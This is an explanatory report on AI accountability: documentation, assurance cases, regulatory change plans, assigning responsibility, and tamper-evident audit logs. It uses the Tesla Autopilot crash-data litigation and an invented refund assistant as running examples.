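Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is a short, standard document that accompanies a trained model and lists its intended uses, unsuitable uses, test data and results for different groups of people. One of their examples was a model that detects smiles in photographs. Testing showed that when it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, which a description of the model's structure would not have revealed.

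System cards describe a whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023, and Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for another system card. These documents contain a great deal of behavioural evidence, but developers largely decide what to test and what to leave out.

### What the AI Act's technical file contains

EU law determines much of what the provider of a high-risk system must write down. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must allow authorities to assess whether the system complies with the AI Act. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may use a simplified form. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include descriptions of the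 system's design and reports of its behaviour.

| Required content | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose, provider's name, version, hardware, user interface and instructions for use | Design |
| Development methods, including any bought-in models; general logic, main design choices and architecture | Design |
| Where relevant, the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data | Design |
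| Human oversight and cybersecurity measures | Design |
| Changes planned in advance, and how the system will continue to comply | Design and behaviour |
| Test methods, test data, accuracy, robustness, possible discrimination, test logs and signed reports | Behaviour |
| Capabilities and limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Behaviour |
| Why the performance measures suit the system | Justification of the tests |
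| Risk management, changes already made and standards applied | The provider's procedures |
| Plan for monitoring performance after release | Behaviour still to be measured |
| Copy of the EU declaration of conformity | The provider's formal statement that it complies |

The provider has to describe the system's "general logic" and what it is designed to optimise for. The makers of a learned model can do this without deriving its behaviour from its settings, so an opaque model does not automatically fail the requirement. Under the annex, the provider must also justify its choice of performance measures, which could expose a serious weakness. Epic's original sepsis model ranked patients well when assessed over a whole hospital stay, but barely better than chance when assessed only on the period before doctors suspected an infection. A provider that reported only the better figure would have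 to explain why it suited an early-warning system.

The documentation can still contain little evidence about safeguards that depend on people. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's duties into checks that an assessor could carry out. It divides them into controls, such as procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure what a system does. Five of the seven checks on robustness and safety are tests, but all seven checks on human oversight are controls. An assessor would confirm, for example, that a person can take over from the system, but would not measure how often people notice its mistakes. An organisation could measure this by mixing 50 known errors into the cases its staff review and counting how many they catch.

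The refund assistant is not a high-risk system, so the invented retailer does not have to produce this file. It could still use the annex as a checklist.

### Building an assurance case

A file can contain everything on that list and still leave the reader to work out whether the system is acceptable. An assurance case adds an argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, for each offshore installation. British law has required one since the early 1990s.

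A team can build a case in six steps:

1. State the main claim, including the version, the use and the standard the system has to meet. No evidence could refute a claim as vague as "the assistant is safe".
2. Divide it into sub-claims, and explain why the main claim follows if all of them are true.
3. Attach evidence to each sub-claim.
4. List the assumptions that connect the evidence to the sub-claim.
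5. Look for defeaters, meaning facts that would make a sub-claim false or its evidence irrelevant, and record what the team did about each.
6. Decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable, and have the person who makes that decision sign and date it.

The invented retailer might start with the main claim that version 1 of the assistant can decide refunds of up to €150 while treating customers at least as well as experienced staff do, paying out wrongly in no more than one conversation in 1,000, and never showing anyone another customer's order. The figures below are also invented.

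| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrongly refuses fewer valid claims than staff, who refuse 3% | 80 wrong refusals in 4,000 valid past claims: 2%, with a 95% range of 1.6% to 2.5% | Reviewers correctly judged which claims were valid; new claims will resemble old ones | Other reviewers disagree about many of the claims; the returns policy changes |
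| It pays out wrongly in no more than one conversation in 1,000 | No wrong refunds in 3,000 independent test conversations | The tests include the tricks that fraudsters will try | A tester finds a form of words that reliably obtains money |
| It never shows a customer a stranger's order | Program code limits it to the logged-in customer's orders; testers could not get round the limit | The login system identifies customers correctly | One disclosure, or another route to the order records |
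| Customers who write in a second language fare no worse than they would with staff | 24 wrong refusals in 1,000 of the 4,000 valid claims: 2.4%, with a range of about 1.5% to 3.6% | The 3% rate for staff also holds for these customers | A true rate above 3%, which the evidence does not rule out |

The sub-claim about strangers' orders relies mainly on an explanation of the system's design, while the others rely on behavioural evidence. An assurance case can use both, so the retailer does not have to choose one method for the whole system.

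The retailer cannot yet sign the main claim. The overall error rate looked good, but the evidence about customers who write in a second language is too weak. If the error rate stayed the same, the retailer would need more than 3,000 valid claims from these customers to show that the rate is below 3%. It could collect them during the silent trial, or it could have staff review every refusal to these customers and narrow the main claim to match.

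Small doubts also add up. Suppose the retailer fixes this gap and its reviewers judge that each of the four sub-claims has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as

5% + 5% + 5% + 5% = 20%.

If the main claim depends on four parts, each 95% certain, and the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one part is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A person who signs the main claim because every part looks "95% certain" is taking a larger risk than she may realise.

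### Arguing towards a chosen conclusion

A team that wants to release a product can write a persuasive case for doing so. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but in his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open when it handed over its work.

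The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the method itself encourages this failure, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports that conclusion. She recommended looking instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

Defenders of assurance cases have adopted much of her advice. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed building a case around its defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Confidence grows as the team eliminates them, and a reader can see how many remain. Such a case would have made the Nimrod's open hazards hard to overlook.

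This reply only partly succeeds, because a team can list ten doubts it knows how to dismiss and omit the one that worries it. The invented retailer should therefore pay someone outside the project to add defeaters, as well as fixing its standards in advance. It should judge her by the problems she finds rather than by whether the release happens on time. She would still work for the retailer, which is one reason for outside review.

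### Approving changes before anyone makes them

An assurance case or a regulator's approval covers one version of a system. Medical device manufacturers might leave known faults in place if every significant update required a new application, but the original approval would soon mean little if they could update freely. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) offers a compromise for devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan for future changes along with the device, and the FDA reviews both. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. The guidance, which the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates to 18 August 2025, is not binding but rests on a power Congress created in 2022.

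As Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain, the plan describes each change, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assesses its benefits and risks. The risks include bias and the combined effect of several changes. An earlier version of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It gives three kinds that may qualify:

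- better performance after retraining on new data of the same kind;
- new inputs or compatible equipment, such as another make of camera;
- use for a particular group within the population for which the FDA has already authorised the device.

For each change, the manufacturer must specify the test data, the measures, the statistical analysis and the result that counts as a pass. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer must also check that the change has not made the device worse in other ways.

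The FDA recommends comparing each new version of a device with both the original and the version it would replace. Suppose a hospital monitor detects 90% of emergencies, and its plan allows each new version's detection rate to be up to two percentage points lower in exchange for fewer false alarms. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could all pass and together lower the rate to 80%. Comparing each version with the original as well would keep the rate at 88% or higher, apart from measurement error.

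A version that fails must not reach patients, and the manufacturer must record the failure. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan. This prevents a company from retesting until a version passes by chance.

Hypothetical examples in the FDA guidance show when a manufacturer needs a new submission. Retraining the hospital monitor to reduce false alarms is within its plan, but if the retrained monitor turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer cannot advertise this without a new submission. Software that examines skin lesions may run on more smartphones if their cameras meet the standard in the plan, but the plan does not cover heat-sensing cameras or a version for patients to use themselves. A manufacturer of ventilator software needs a new submission even for a change listed in its plan if it judges the results against a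 different reference standard from the one it had promised.

Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too. A manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be selling the device illegally, and the agency can seek an injunction or seize the product.

The regulator approves the test before anyone knows the result, which makes it harder to argue towards a chosen conclusion. But this arrangement works only for changes that the manufacturer can foresee and control. The invented retailer could write a similar plan for adding a product category or rewording its instructions to the model. For each change, it would replay the 4,000 past claims and require a wrong-refusal rate no higher than its staff's. It could not list the model developer's future updates because it does not know what they will change, so a new underlying model would fall outside the plan and need a new assurance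 case.

### Many contributors and no owner

Bovens's problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot tell who did what, also affects people inside the organisation. Suppose the invented assistant refuses hundreds of valid claims for faulty kettles. An engineer wrote an ambiguous instruction, a manager wanted fewer refunds, a tester left faulty goods out of the tests and the model developer issued an update. Each contributed, and each can truthfully say the failure would not have happened without the others.

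Organisations do not agree on whom to blame when an AI system goes wrong. In *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, Gaetano (2026) reports studies that variously name the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI* recommends a continuous chain of human responsibility from design to use. For example, it suggests that a team choosing a model's data should log who took part in the decision and why they chose that data.

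Such a log helps an investigator reconstruct what happened, but it does not prevent a group from approving a release because each member trusts the others. Every important decision needs one person who has the authority to block it and is accountable for approving it. Other people can still be responsible for their own work.

### Operators who take the blame

Naming one person can also go wrong, because an organisation may name whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents and their media coverage, and found that people may hold an operator responsible who had little control over an automated system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

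Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about her work, mentions the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of Air France flight 447 and the safety driver of an Uber test car. In the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, an indicator led the operators to believe that a valve had closed when it had stuck open. On flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in a situation they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, and all 228 people on board died.

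The Uber case is harder to judge. In 2018 one of the company's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had not identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking for whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

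Vasquez could have braked, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber relied on a person's attention as the last defence against its software's errors, and people find it difficult to stay alert while a machine does nearly all the work. Under Elish's argument, a forum can still hold the operator responsible, but it has reason to keep asking questions after finding an operator's mistake, especially about who designed a job in which that mistake was likely.

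### Rules that name individuals

British financial regulation places responsibility much higher in the organisation. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 2016, and the government later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve the people who fill the most senior posts, and a written statement sets out what each is responsible for. The regulator can fine or ban a manager if the firm breaks a rule in her area and the regulator shows that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Saying she did not know is a weak defence if a reasonable manager would have found out.

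Buying in an AI model raises a problem much like the one the bank TSB faced in 2018, when it moved its customers to a new computer platform that a sister company had built and would run. The move failed badly, and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check the supplier's assurances that it was ready. The regulator did not need to show that he had caused the technical faults or could have explained them.

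The AI Act requires organisations to assign responsibility but leaves more of the details to them. The European Commission's *Article 17* requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, the written procedures it uses to control its work. This must include "an accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for everything from testing to incident reports. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a European standard on quality management for AI providers appeared in October 2026. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that the draft assigned responsibility to top management. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* adds that once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider following it meets the duties the standard covers.

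The Act also requires the people responsible for tests to sign and date the reports. The provider's declaration of conformity must state who signed it, their function and on whose behalf they signed, according to the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. A signature makes it easy to find someone to question, but the signatory acts for the provider, which still has the duty to comply.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The provider must make oversight workable. According to activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to override the system's output, stop the system safely, and stay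 aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends.

These duties address part of Elish's concern, because an overseer without training or authority does not meet the standard. They do not ensure that the overseer has enough time to think, unless "support" includes it. They also do not make the manager who set the overseer's workload personally answerable to the regulator, as the British regime might in a bank.

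### Who answers for the refund assistant

An organisation can check any assignment of responsibility by asking whether the person has the information to recognise a problem, the authority to stop the system and something to lose if she ignores the problem. Abarca had the seniority to demand better information, and the fine gave other managers a reason to do so. An operator in a moral crumple zone has much to lose but too little information or authority. An executive who signs a release and changes jobs before the results arrive may have the information and authority but little reason to use them.

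For the invented retailer, the assignments might look like this:

| Role | Answers for | Information | Power to stop | Something to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board member | Appointing a competent owner and paying for a manual alternative | Quarterly results and every serious incident | The whole assistant | Her seat on the board |
| Head of customer service, who signs the main claim | The decision to release the assistant and keep it running | The full assurance case and weekly error counts | The whole assistant | Her bonus and, after serious neglect, her post |
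| Lead engineer | The released version, the €150 limit and access to orders | Code, change records and test results | Any update, and the assistant in an emergency | His bonus and promotion |
| Head of testing | Complete and honest test reports, including failures | All test conversations and results | Any release with incomplete tests | Her post if she hides a failure, but not if she delays a release |
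| Finance manager | Detecting fraud and unusual losses | Daily refund totals | All automatic payments | Part of his bonus |
| Refund reviewer | Careful decisions on the claims she reviews | The conversation, order record and policy | Any single decision, and the assistant after a serious error | Disciplinary action for carelessness, but not for the assistant's errors |

The refund reviewer is most likely to become a crumple zone. If the assistant sends her 600 refusals to confirm in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has 45 seconds for each. She cannot read a long conversation and check the order in that time, so she will probably confirm almost all of them. If the retailer then tells the kettle's owner that "a member of staff reviewed your claim", it is citing her review to support a decision she had no real chance to examine. The head of customer service set the workload and should answer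 for it.

Having something to lose can also give people the wrong incentive. If the head of customer service earns a bonus for reducing staff costs, she loses money by stopping the assistant. The retailer could instead tie the bonus to the share of valid claims it pays on time, and have someone outside her department count them. It should also guarantee that nobody who stops the assistant in good faith will suffer for it, even if the alarm is false.

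The assignments must still hold when staff change. When the head of customer service leaves, her successor should read the assurance case, ask what has changed since the last signature and sign it herself. If she won't sign, the retailer should have its staff handle refunds again until somebody has dealt with her doubts.

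## What records must a running system leave, and why should anyone trust them?

A signed assurance case shows what an organisation believed about a system before release. After an accident, a court also needs to know what the system did at the time. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla had a detailed record of this but told the victims' lawyers for more than a year that it had none.

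### The crash data Tesla said it did not have

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and adjust the car's speed, but the driver was supposed to stay in control. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

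Within about three minutes, the car packed its camera video and other data into a single file, called a collision snapshot, and sent it to Tesla. A server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report that this was standard practice for Teslas.

About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a drive for him but said the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence that contradicted it.

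Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla, and in May 2023 their lawyers began asking for the crash data. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs. Tesla normally finds a snapshot by looking up the ID number of the car's Autopilot computer or of the trip. Neither number was in its index, so Tesla concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In May 2024 it told the court that it had no more data.

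The lawyers obtained the car's computers from the police that August. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but a hacker advising the lawyers, known online as greentheonly, objected because starting it could trigger a software update and overwrite the data. He worked from an exact copy of the computer's memory instead. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted that it had held the snapshot on its servers all along.

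The hacker used the data to make a video of what the car had detected. The car had identified a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, which it would reach in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 miles per hour, but it had still planned a path straight through the parked Tahoe. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video helped Tesla because it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The victims' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The video established what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide who was at fault.

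Tesla called its failure to find the snapshot a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its lawyer later told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". The victims' lawyers alleged that Tesla had hidden the data and tried to destroy it, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against the company without a trial. She refused in April 2025. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but she was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She ordered Tesla to pay what the victims' lawyers and their experts had spent recovering and testing the data.

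### What the jury decided

In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

According to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), the only claims that went to trial were that Tesla had designed the car defectively and had failed to warn drivers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, lists three features that the victims' lawyers said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braking for obstacles outside the lane. The jury could find Tesla liable on these claims without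 deciding whether the company had hidden anything.

Some commentators think the missing data affected the result anyway. The discussion of punitive damages in Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data, as well as Tesla's history of crashes and its exaggeration of what Autopilot could do. An anonymous source familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". That is plausible, but the jury's figures do not show how much of the award, if any, was a response to the missing data.

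Whether Tesla acted deliberately is a separate question. Electrek (2025) quotes Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the victims, as saying that Tesla had all the data within minutes of the crash. That fits the judge's finding of a careless search as well as it fits deliberate action. But an engineer on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database.

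Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* goes further and says Tesla lied. It also says the trial judge found "willful" violations in October 2025, but that finding came from another judge, Michael Robinson, in a different wrongful-death case, which Electrek had covered separately.

Tesla (2025) requested a new trial, arguing that the court should not have let the jury hear evidence about the data dispute. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Bloom rejected the request in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the victims' losses. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128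 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

Whatever the appeal court decides, the case shows that keeping a record is not enough if the company cannot find it. The victims' lawyers learned the truth only because the police had kept a second copy that Tesla did not control. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and he could not extract it from a car that crashed today.

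### What a useful record contains

*Accountability Capture*, the study of record-keeping that applies Bovens's model, distinguishes between records *from* a system, which show what it did, and records *about* it, which show how people built, tested and approved it. An evidence trail has to link the two. The collision snapshot came from the car and could show that the car had detected a pedestrian. Finding out who decided that drivers could use Autopilot on that road would require records about the car.

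Suppose the invented retailer's assistant refunds €120 for a coffee machine that a customer wants to return after 41 days, although the policy allows 30. A useful entry might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 June 2026, 20:41 | Which policy and software should have applied? |
| Input | The customer's messages, in full | What did she ask for, and did she mislead the assistant? |
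| Model and instructions | Model release 7, instructions version 12 | Which system did this, and which test results apply to it? |
| Tools used | Order lookup: delivered 29 April. Policy lookup: last Christmas's policy, 60 days. Payment: €120 | What information did the assistant have, and what did it do? |
| Permissions | Refunds of up to €150 without approval | Did it stay within its limits? |
| Human approval of this refund | None required or given | Did anyone check the decision? |
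| Human approval of this version | Head of customer service, 2 June | Who answers for releasing it? |
| Output | The assistant's replies, in full | What did the retailer promise the customer? |

The entry shows that the policy lookup had returned an expired document that allowed 60 days. This is a likely cause of the mistake, and nobody could have found it from the conversation alone. To check, the retailer could rerun the conversation 100 times with the current policy and the same model and instruction versions. If the assistant almost always refused, the expired document would explain the mistake. The retailer could then search its records for every other conversation in which the lookup returned that document.

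None of this requires anyone to explain how the model works. But the record alone does not prove the cause, so the retailer has to rerun the conversation. The records in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) likewise show what happened and in what order, but not that one event caused another.

The retailer should record refusals as fully as refunds, because the finance manager may notice a wrong refund payment, but a wrong refusal may leave nothing except an unhappy customer.

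### How long the AI Act requires companies to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For most systems the Act does not list what each entry must contain. But logs from systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

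Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. These duties take effect at the same time as the Act's other postponed high-risk duties, and do not apply to the invented refund assistant.

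Six months is short compared with the time people take to bring a claim. Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla almost two years after the crash, and the lawyers began asking for the data two years after that. By contrast, Article 18 of the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. A company that kept only the minimum could therefore show a court how it had designed and tested the system, but not what the system did to the person suing.

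An organisation should base how long it keeps records on how long people have to make a claim. In England, for example, a customer generally has six years to sue for breach of contract. A retailer might keep the full customer conversation for as long as complaints are common, then only what it would need to defend or correct the decision. It should suspend deletion for any case where it expects a dispute.

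### How a hash chain exposes changes

A court may also wonder whether the company has altered its records. The articles on logging do not require the provider to make such changes detectable. Ojewale and colleagues propose using a hash chain to make them detectable.

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data. Anyone who runs the same program on the same data gets the same hash, and even a small change almost certainly produces a different one. In a hash chain, each record includes the previous record's hash, and the program calculates the new record's hash from both its contents and that earlier hash.

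In a simplified example with three refunds, the system calculates each hash by multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the refund in euros, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The chain starts from an agreed value of 1.

| Record | Refund | Previous hash | Calculation | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40 | 1 | 31 × 1 + 40 = 71 | 71 |
| 2 | €120 | 71 | 31 × 71 + 120 = 2,321 | 90 |
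| 3 | €25 | 90 | 31 × 90 + 25 = 2,815 | 2 |

Suppose an employee of the invented retailer wants to hide the wrong refund and changes €120 to €20. Anyone who recalculates the hash for record 2 now gets 87, but the stored hash is still 90. If the employee changes that hash to 87 as well, record 3 no longer matches, because it contains the old hash, 90. Putting 87 into record 3 changes that record's hash from 2 to 6. The employee therefore has to recalculate the hash of every later record to hide a change to one.

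Deleting record 2 also breaks the chain, because record 3 contains the hash 90, but the record now before it is record 1, whose hash is 71.

This toy calculation would be useless in practice because it has only 97 possible results. Changing the refund to €23 would leave the hash of record 2 at 90, and nobody would notice. Ojewale and colleagues hash the whole record, including the time and the model version, with SHA-256, a standard method that has about 10⁷⁷ possible results. Nobody has published a practical way to alter a record and keep the same SHA-256 hash.

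### What a hash chain cannot catch

The retailer owns the whole chain, so it can rewrite all of it. If it changes the €120 refund and recalculates every later hash, the new chain is consistent, but it ends in 6 instead of 2.

An outsider can detect the change only with a copy of the original final hash. The retailer could send the latest hash to its external accountant every night. If the accountant received a 2 on 9 June and the chain for that day later ends in a 6, somebody has changed it. The accountant can check this without seeing any customer's conversation. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which an outside service records the hash and when it arrived. The retailer could still rewrite the day's records before sending the hash, so sending it more often gives better protection.

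An outside copy also lets an auditor detect records deleted from the end of the chain. Ojewale and colleagues say that an auditor can detect missing records by recalculating the hashes, and this works for a record removed from the middle. But if the retailer deletes record 3, the remaining two still form a valid chain that ends in 90, so the auditor needs another source to know that there was a third.

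A hash chain does not detect events that were never logged. Suppose a fault lets the assistant issue refunds without recording them. The chain will pass every check, although the log is incomplete. The finance manager could find the gap by comparing the log with the bank's records. If the log shows 412 refunds for a day and the bank shows 415, three are missing from the log.

A refused refund leaves no bank record, so the retailer needs something else to check its log against. It could email each customer a copy of the conversation and the hash of its record. A customer whose refusal is missing from the log, or whose conversation differs from the retailer's version, could then prove the discrepancy. In the Tesla case, the car provided this kind of independent evidence because it had stored the server's confirmation that the snapshot had arrived.

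The chain also preserves false entries. If the software records the wrong model version, the hash will only show that nobody changed the entry later. A hash chain also would not have helped Tesla find the snapshot. To guard against both problems, the invented retailer could choose 20 refund decisions at random each month and ask someone outside the project to reconstruct them from the records, time each reconstruction, and report any decisions she cannot find. The exercise would reveal a broken index before a court asked for the data.

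### A record that includes people's decisions

Ojewale and colleagues want a single audit trail to cover both a system's technical history and the decisions people made about it. They imagine a bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model and instructions the assistant was using, who approved them and whether anyone made an emergency change. In many organisations this information is scattered across software tools, configuration files and email threads.

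Their design has three layers. In the *capture* layer, small programs inside existing tools record events such as a test, a release or a change to the instructions. People enter their decisions as separate records of three kinds:

- *Approvals* authorise a dataset, a release or a wider rollout.
- *Waivers* allow an exception to a normal control, with conditions or an end date.
- *Attestations* state that something is true, such as that the tests are complete.

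Each decision record includes the decision's owner, the reasons and references to the supporting evidence. The *store* layer links all these records in a hash chain. Each organisation or program that adds records can also sign them digitally, so readers can tell who wrote what. In the *use* layer, auditors check the chain and search it, for example to find what changed between two versions. The system can also record who inspected the evidence.

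The trail can also help an organisation enforce a rule that every release record must be preceded by an approval record, because a missing approval would be obvious. The head of customer service at the invented retailer might have approved version 12 of the instructions but not the switch to model release 7. An auditor could find that by comparing two entries, without relying on anyone's memory.

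The design also covers systems that several companies build together. A model developer may refuse to hand over its internal logs, but it could give the retailer a signed statement of the model's version and a reference to its own record. The retailer would need the developer to agree to this, preferably before anything went wrong.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source prototype in Python to show that the design is feasible. It can record training runs, releases, requests to the model and human approvals, and it reports the first place where a chain breaks. It does not encrypt the records or control who can read them, so an organisation with sensitive data would have to add encryption and access controls.

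### Privacy and cost

A log detailed enough to investigate a refund may contain a customer's name, address and account of a family illness. If the hypothetical retailer keeps everything, a thief or a curious employee can see more private information. European data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A log that cannot be changed seems to conflict with the duty to delete.

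The retailer can reduce the conflict by storing conversations separately and putting only their hashes in the chain. It can then delete a conversation without breaking the chain, and until it does, anyone can check the conversation against its hash. Ojewale and colleagues similarly record hashes and shortened summaries, and keep the fuller logs under stricter access controls. The retailer still has to choose a sensible deletion date, because nobody can reconstruct a conversation from its hash, and once the conversation is deleted the retailer can no longer show a court what the assistant promised.

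Deleting data for privacy can destroy evidence of unfair treatment. *Accountability Capture* gives the example of a British police force whose face recognition system deleted the images of people it did not recognise, which later made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. The retailer would have the same problem if it deleted every refused claim after a week. It could keep a random sample of refusals for longer, with names and addresses removed, to check how customers who write in a second language fare.

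Storage is expensive for some products. *Accountability Capture* cites research in which mobile apps generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes. The invented retailer would spend little on storage, because a million conversations a year at 20 kilobytes each would need only 20 gigabytes. It would spend more on connecting the systems, controlling access and having people check the records. Logging software can also introduce security weaknesses. In 2021, researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a logging tool that many companies used.

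Some companies also object that their records could help competitors or people who sue them. Several practitioners in the survey behind *Accountability Capture* worried about leaks to competitors. The need for secrecy can justify restricting who sees a record, but a company that answers to a court cannot reasonably refuse to keep one because it might lose a lawsuit. Missing records can also harm a company. Tesla had to pay for the other side's investigation, and in some cases courts may presume facts against a party that withholds evidence.

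### How record-keeping changes the work it records

The main concern of *Accountability Capture* is that people change how they work when someone starts recording it. It builds on Philip Agre's 1993 argument that organisations rearrange activities so that computers can track them. A record may then describe a version of the work that suits the recording system and leave out whatever does not fit.

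To find out whether this happens in practice, Shreya Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They selected 100 who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The 100 came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years of experience.

The effects were mixed. Of the 100, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Some described colleagues who had become more careful or taken documentation more seriously. But 23 said that employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One reported that people had altered large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

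In 47 cases, organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, which may help explain the resistance. Some respondents said colleagues had become depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Employees have good reason to keep things out of a log if their company introduced it to hold itself to account and then uses it to rank them.

The survey is good evidence that these effects occur but weak evidence of how common they are. The participants did not come from a random sample of organisations, and they described their colleagues' behaviour from memory. The researchers also did not compare similar workplaces with and without record-keeping. The percentages therefore cannot show whether a new log at the invented retailer would do more good than harm.

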